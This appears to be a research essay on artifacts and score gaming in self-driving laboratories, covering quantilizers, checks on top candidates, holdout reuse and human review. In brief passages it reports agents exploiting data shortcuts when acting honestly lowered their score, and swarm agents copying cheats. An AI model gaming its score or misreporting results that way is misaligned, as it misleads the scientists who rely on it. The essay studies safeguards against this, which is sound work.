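Current laboratory agents leave much of the judging to people. In *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a language-model agent sets up a Bayesian optimization program, monitors its progress and interprets the results. The program chooses most of the experiments.

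In one test, the agent looked for a mixture of ethanol and a detergent whose droplets would meet a surface at an angle of 65 degrees. A camera photographed each droplet and software measured the angle. The operator approved the work in small steps. The program recorded every failed experiment as 180 degrees, the farthest possible angle from the target. After it proposed a mixture with more ethanol than the equipment could prepare, it recorded 180 degrees and kept its next eight suggestions below 20 per cent ethanol.

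Two later mixtures contained 30 to 36 per cent ethanol, close to the best mixtures so far. The camera failed to find the edges of their droplets, so the program recorded 180 degrees for them too and treated a promising region as a bad one. An experimenter found that the backlight had shifted slightly. Nobody told the agent, but when it reviewed the results, it recognised that a failed measurement should count as missing data. The operator approved its proposal for a new campaign that kept the 18 valid results and retried failed measurements. The best angle eventually improved from 71.4 to 67.8 degrees, still short of the target.

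In their abstract, Möller and colleagues credit the agent with identifying and correcting a measurement failure. The agent corrected how the program recorded failures, but a person found out why the camera had failed. The agent had no access to the information that would have revealed the moving light, so the researchers recommend giving agents camera images and other raw data.

Raw data did help in a second test, where the agent tried to improve the yield of a chemical reaction. The first experiment returned a yield of zero, which can mean a missed peak, so the operator asked the agent to investigate. The agent retrieved the full spectrum, confirmed that the instrument had completed the planned scans, and found only background noise where the product's signal should have been, so the zero was probably correct.

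People also kept control of other steps in that campaign. A technician had to confirm the arrangement of the vials before the chemistry could begin, and the operator could inspect a request before it reached the equipment. But the agent wrote part of its own objective. The operator asked for greener conditions as well as a higher yield, and the agent devised a formula that penalized heavy use of reagents and light. The formula resembled ones that people had written for earlier campaigns, but an agent that both writes a score and optimizes it could overlook the same drawback in both tasks.

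AutoLabs, an agent from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, checks its own instructions before a robot carries them out. According to R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop*, the agent compares them with a list that covers units, timing and transfers between plates. Checking with this list made the procedures more accurate, while checking without it caught more errors in chemical amounts but sometimes added unnecessary steps. A person still reviews the instructions before the robot starts. These checks can find a wrong volume in a protocol, but they cannot reveal that an instrument will misread the sample.

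Human judgement takes time. Möller and colleagues cite a catalysis study by Cooper and colleagues in which people spent 34.7 hours reasoning about 160 experiments, while an agent spent about one hour and ran experiments twice as fast. But the language model made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught, so some of the time saved has to go into deciding which of its results to review.

### Which findings carry over to physical work

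In both settings, a default value used in place of a missing result misled the search. The value was 3 in Wahi's software and 180 degrees in the droplet program.

None of these studies tested whether a physical laboratory agent would exploit an artifact less often if it had to judge whether each experiment was valid. The agents in *BAITBENCH* could find the shortcut in their data, but an agent that receives only a droplet's angle cannot see that a lamp has moved, so self-judgement might help even less than it did in *BAITBENCH*. An agent with raw spectra or images could do better, but it would still have to act on the problem when doing so lowered its score, which the agents in *BAITBENCH* often failed to do.

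A laboratory agent may also pay less attention to its readings than in the earlier examples. Möller and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gupta and colleagues replaced agents' measured results with randomly shuffled ones and found almost no change in performance. The agents seem to have chosen experiments mainly from prior knowledge. Such an agent would be unlikely to pursue an artifact because of false readings, but it also wouldn't learn much from accurate ones.

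Vaid's swarm experiments involved only programming problems, and no one has tested whether artifacts spread between laboratory agents. Artifacts might spread more easily than cheats, because Vaid's agents had to break an explicit rule to copy a cheat, whereas a laboratory agent that copies a high-scoring recipe is doing what its designers intended. But a recipe that exploits a fault in an instrument works only on instruments with the same fault, which could limit how far it spreads.

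## Limiting the search and checking its winners

An agent that recognises an artifact may still submit it, so a laboratory needs safeguards that don't depend on the agent's judgement. The worked example with one artifact per 1,000 candidates offers a way to compare such safeguards. Each artifact in it has a measured value of 6 and a true value of −1. A laboratory that tests 1,000 candidates and picks the one with the highest measured value gets an artifact 63 per cent of the time, and the average true value of its pick is 0.43.

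### Stopping early

The simplest safeguard is to test fewer candidates. Stopping at about 100 raises the pick's average value to its maximum of 1.93 and cuts the chance that it is an artifact to 9.5 per cent. But it misses the better ordinary candidates that a larger search would find.

The laboratory also has to know when to stop. Khalaf and colleagues calculate the stopping point for language models from a sample of answers that have both a score and a true value. Let u be the fraction of candidates that score below a given one, and V(u) the average true value at that rank. Their method assumes that the expected true value of the best of n turns only once as n grows, and it finds the turning point by solving

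∫ V(u) · (1 + n ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0,

where u runs from 0 to 1. The bracket is negative below the rank e^(−1/n) and positive above it, so testing one more candidate shifts weight from the lower ranks to the higher ones. For n = 100, the boundary is at the 99th percentile. The answer therefore depends heavily on the true values of the top 1 per cent.

Language models can supply that information easily. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues had 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts and used a separate reward model's scores in place of the true value. But a laboratory that measured the true value of 100 random candidates would have only about one from the top 1 per cent. It would also have a 90 per cent chance of seeing no artifact, in which case the calculation would favour continuing the search.

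Limiting the number of experiments also works badly for a guided search. The search in the earlier example reached its artifact after about 38 trials, well before a limit of 100.

### Picking at random from the top readings

A laboratory that already has 1,000 readings can choose among the high ones instead of always taking the highest. In 2016, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, which ranks the options by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With 1,000 candidates and q = 1 per cent, it picks from the ten highest readings. On average, one of those ten is an artifact, so the chance of picking an artifact is 10 per cent.

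| Random pick from the top | Chance of an artifact | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 readings (q = 10%) | 1% | 1.55 |
| 20 readings (q = 2%) | 5% | 2.01 |
| 10 readings (q = 1%) | 10% | 2.05 |
| 5 readings (q = 0.5%) | 20% | 1.88 |
| 1 reading (the highest) | 63% | 0.43 |

Using q = 1 per cent gives a slightly better result than stopping at 100 candidates, with almost the same risk. But it takes ten times as many experiments, so a laboratory that hasn't run them yet would usually do better to stop early.

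The quantilizer's advantage is a guarantee that holds however high the artifacts read. If the original distribution produces a candidate a with probability D(a), the quantilizer picks it with probability at most D(a)/q. For any harm that is never negative, it follows that

expected harm ≤ (expected harm of a pick from the original distribution) / q.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer that picks from the top 10 per cent can do at most ten times the expected harm of the original distribution, and one that picks from the top 1 per cent can do at most 100 times. Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better.

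Some gentler selection methods lack this protection. One that Khalaf and colleagues tune picks a candidate at random, weighted by e^(λM), so a larger λ favours high readings more strongly. When this method is applied directly to the 1,000 readings in the example, the average true value never exceeds about 0.7, whatever the λ, because an artifact's exceptional reading gives it an enormous weight. Khalaf and colleagues avoid this by first converting scores to ranks. With ranks, the method can do about as well as stopping at 100 candidates.

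Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the guarantee in terms of true value. If readings never understate the true value, and overstate it by k on average across the original distribution, then the quantilizer's average true value is at least its average reading minus k/q. Suppose the laboratory in the example has averaged away its noise. Each artifact overstates the true value by 7, and one candidate in 1,000 is an artifact, so k is 0.007 and k/q is 0.7. The ten highest readings average 3.01, which guarantees an average true value of at least 2.31. The actual average is also 2.31, because all the artifacts are among those ten.

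The guarantee fails if the instrument can badly underestimate good candidates. Suppose the software misses the product's peak in a few excellent recipes. Those large underestimates can cancel the overestimates elsewhere, so the readings look accurate on average. The quantilizer then discards the excellent recipes because their readings are low, and keeps the overestimated ones.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated games with flawed scores. In all three, they beat systems trained to maximize the score. A quantilizer with q = 1 per cent did much better than imitation of recorded human play in one game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only game to which the guarantee applied. The quantilizers learned from a limited number of recorded games and only approximated a true quantilizer, so practical versions may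 not achieve what the theory guarantees.

The protection from picking at random among the highest readings also depends on the original distribution. If a guided search has built 50 of its 1,000 recipes around one artifact, all of the ten highest readings may come from that artifact, and then a random pick among them gives no protection. The laboratory would need to draw its candidates from a source that the readings have not influenced, such as random recipes or ones that chemists already use. MIRI notes that quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. A laboratory that ran 20 rounds, each with a 10 per cent risk of picking an artifact, would pick at least one in 88 per cent of campaigns.

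*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which studies language models, keeps the full search but subtracts a penalty from the scores of unusual candidates before picking the best. A laboratory could similarly penalize a well whose full spectrum looks unlike those of earlier samples, which might catch a cloudy one. But a real breakthrough may also look unusual, and it would then be penalized too.

### Checking the highest readings

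In the example, independent checks on a few winners work much better than any of these limits. If the laboratory has a reference method that artifacts do not affect, it can check the candidate with the highest reading, then the next, and stop at the first one that passes. With one artifact expected among the 1,000 candidates, this takes two checks on average, and the accepted candidate has a value of 2.90.

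The number of artifacts follows a Poisson distribution to a close approximation. The chance that the top three readings are all artifacts is the chance of having at least three, which is

1 − e⁻¹(1 + 1 + ½) = 0.08.

Checking three top-ranked candidates therefore finds at least one sound candidate 92 per cent of the time. Three candidates picked at random would include an artifact only 0.3 per cent of the time.

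If the reference is also precise, a few more checks help with ordinary noise. Measuring the top ten with it and keeping the one with the highest true value gives about 3.2, nearly as good as a perfect instrument would achieve on all 1,000.

The cost of checking depends on the reference. If one check costs as much as 50 ordinary readings, two checks add 10 per cent to the cost of the campaign and ten add 50 per cent. If the reference passes one artifact in ten, the laboratory ends up with an artifact in 9.5 per cent of campaigns. That is about the same risk as stopping at 100 candidates, but the laboratory's average result is still much better, at about 2.5.

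Larger searches need more checks. With 10,000 candidates, about ten artifacts outrank the best ordinary candidate, so the laboratory needs 11 checks on average to reach it. That candidate is worth 3.44, which is 0.54 more than with 1,000 candidates, but finding it takes ten times as many experiments and more than five times as many checks. A laboratory that can run only a few checks should therefore limit its search too. If it can run only three and uses an average material when all three candidates fail, it does best with about 700 candidates, compared with about 100 when it can run no checks.

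### When many winners share one fault

These calculations assume that the candidates are independent, but a guided search concentrates its experiments where readings are high. Its top 50 readings may all come from small variations on one recipe. If that recipe's high reading is an artifact, checks on the top three will all fail for the same reason, and the laboratory will have to check all 50 before it reaches a different recipe.

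A better plan is to group similar recipes and check the best one in each group. When a check fails, the laboratory can set aside the whole group until someone finds the cause. In the earlier example of a search that restarted ten times, at least one climb led to the artifact in 69 per cent of campaigns. Checking the best recipe from each climb takes at most ten checks and almost always leaves a real improvement to choose. With these checks, restarting helps because it provides alternatives, although it made the unchecked search worse.

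Grouping by recipe can separate mixtures that share a fault. Two very different mixtures may both turn cloudy, so passing over one doesn't remove the other. Comparing their full spectra as well might reveal the shared fault. A group can also contain both a real improvement and an artifact, and if the artifact is the one checked, its failure would hide the improvement. Smaller groups reduce this risk but need more checks.

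Laboratories already screen candidates with quick, cheap tests and confirm the best with more expensive ones, as Chen and colleagues describe for soft-matter experiments. An optimizer can also learn from both kinds of measurement. Torresi and Friederich (2025), in *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs*, found that using intermediate measurements alongside the final one substantially improved the search across a wide range of scenarios. But if a laboratory feeds its independent check back to the optimizer, the check becomes part of the score. Although the combined score is harder to exploit, the optimizer can now find conditions that score falsely well on both measurements, and the laboratory no longer has a separate one to reveal them.

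### How a withheld reference wears out

A reference can lose its independence even if the optimizer never sees its data. Statisticians have studied the same problem in data analysis, where researchers draw conclusions from part of their data and test them on the rest, called the holdout. If one test's result influences the next analysis, that analysis is no longer independent of the holdout.

In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues show how large the effect can be. They generated 20,000 cases, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random label, and set half of the cases aside as a holdout. Because the labels were random, no rule could predict them with more than 50 per cent accuracy. A simulated analyst built a rule from 500 measurements that were correlated with the label in the first half and had a correlation of the same sign in the holdout. The rule appeared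 to be more than 63 per cent accurate on the holdout because it combined many small chance correlations with the holdout labels.

Their longer paper, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), measures in bits how much information the holdout's answers reveal. If the earlier answers contain k bits, the analyst could have seen at most 2ᵏ different sets of answers. Suppose that any analysis chosen without those answers has a probability β of passing by luck. For an analysis chosen after seeing them, the probability is at most 2ᵏβ. With β = 0.1 per cent, five pass-or-fail answers raise this limit to 3.2 per cent, and ten raise it above 100 per cent, where it no longer guarantees anything. A single answer given to three digits carries about ten bits, so it raises the limit about as much as ten pass-or-fail answers.

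This matters for a loop that patches its score after every failed check and runs the search again. If each check returned only pass or fail, and the loop stopped at the first pass, little information would leak. All the results before each new check would have to be failures, so ten attempts would raise the chance of a lucky pass to at most 1 per cent. But a bare "fail" is not enough to repair a score. Whoever writes the patch will want to know which sample failed and by how much, and the new score can end up fitting those particular samples.

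Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm that controls the analyst's access to the holdout. If a result on the main data agrees with the holdout within a slightly randomized tolerance, the algorithm returns the result from the main data, so the analyst learns only that the two agree. Otherwise it returns the holdout result with added noise. In the experiment with random labels, this prevented the false accuracy. Hardt (2015), one of the researchers, explains in a blog post that the permitted number of uses grows roughly with the square of the holdout's size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a stricter version that returns only yes or no.

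A laboratory with 20 reference samples probably could not use the noisy version, because the noise needed to hide any one sample's influence would obscure the answer. It could more easily limit answers to pass or fail, or make fresh samples for each check. Fresh samples solve the statistical problem because their random errors did not influence the patch.

They don't help if the reference method has a fault. Suppose the reference passes every sound candidate but also 10 per cent of artifacts. If the laboratory checks only the winner of one search, it accepts an artifact 6 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that it patches the score after each failure and searches again until a candidate passes. If each patch leaves other artifacts as common as before, the chance of accepting an artifact rises to 15 per cent. Patches that remove whole classes of artifacts would lower this figure, but repeated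 rejection still selects for artifacts that the reference cannot detect.

Wahi makes a related distinction for language models. New test cases can reveal that a system has memorized the old ones, but they won't reveal a fault in the judge if the same judge scores them. In a laboratory, the equivalent of a new judge is another physical method, so the best choice for the final check is a method that was not used in earlier patches.

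### Tests on real equipment

Few studies have tested these safeguards on real equipment. The clearest example from 2025 or 2026 is the structured-light hardware test in *OPERA*, which used a separate laser instrument as the reference. Five scans with that instrument varied by only 1.2 micrometres, far less than the 100-micrometre error the test used as its reference level, so the instrument was precise enough. The researchers also fixed the comparison area in advance, so nobody could pick a flattering part of the surface afterwards. No hardware result went back to the agent, so it could not learn anything about the reference from the test.

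A larger test of independent validation took place only in simulation. Language-model agents generated 53 working optical procedures, and the researchers froze each one and ran it on 12 new problems. The validation rejected 11 of the 53, along with all three faulty procedures the researchers had planted. Another 17 ran properly but did worse than existing methods. Three planted faults are too few to show how often this kind of validation would miss a real fault.

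No physical self-driving laboratory seems to have published a comparison of early stopping, random selection among the top candidates and checks on winners in 2025 or 2026. None seems to have measured how quickly a reference loses its value when a loop keeps patching its score. The numerical comparisons above come from a simple model, and the best choice in a real laboratory would depend on how common measurement artifacts are there.

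### Using a small amount of human review

A laboratory with few staff can leave most decisions to the machines, but the optimizer should not have permission to change the analysis software. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) notes that this software often infers the score from raw data, either by fitting a physical model or by machine learning.

An agent can still propose a change to the score, and it may be the first to notice that one is needed, but a person or a separate system should decide whether to accept it. They can test the new score without running new experiments by applying it to stored data from earlier samples, including known artifacts, and checking which samples rank higher than before. Chen and colleagues recommend recording the information and tools an agent used, the constraints it checked and the experiment that actually ran. If the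 laboratory also records each version of the score, it can trace a suspicious improvement to a change in the software.

The reference and the rule for accepting a result should also stay outside the optimizer's control. If the laboratory sets the rule after seeing the results, it can always find one that the winner passes. *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* borrows from preregistration, in which researchers commit to a test before they see the data, and keeps some of its evidence sealed. It cites a study by Vepa that registered a test of voltages predicted by machine learning for sodium-battery cathodes and then reported that the predictions had failed. Hardt objects that preregistration is often too restrictive, because analysis changes as researchers learn. A laboratory can avoid most of this restriction by fixing only the final test and letting the search adapt.

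People must also decide whether the score measures the right thing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that a self-driving lab automatically discards a film if the model expected it to conduct well but it measures poorly. The lab has no such automatic check on whether the measured quantity represents the property scientists care about, or whether a result holds outside the range of conditions tested.

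If a technician has time for 20 independent checks in a campaign of 1,000 experiments, most should go to the best recipe in each distinct group, because an error there would change what the laboratory chooses. Some checks should take place during the campaign. If the search settles on an artifact at experiment 200, a check at experiment 250 can save the remaining 750, while a check at the end can only reject the result.

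A few checks should go to recipes that scored zero, in case the software missed a good one. If 10 per cent of the zeros are wrong, five checks have a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one. The technician should save the last few checks until the score and the recipe are final, and use a method that has not influenced either.
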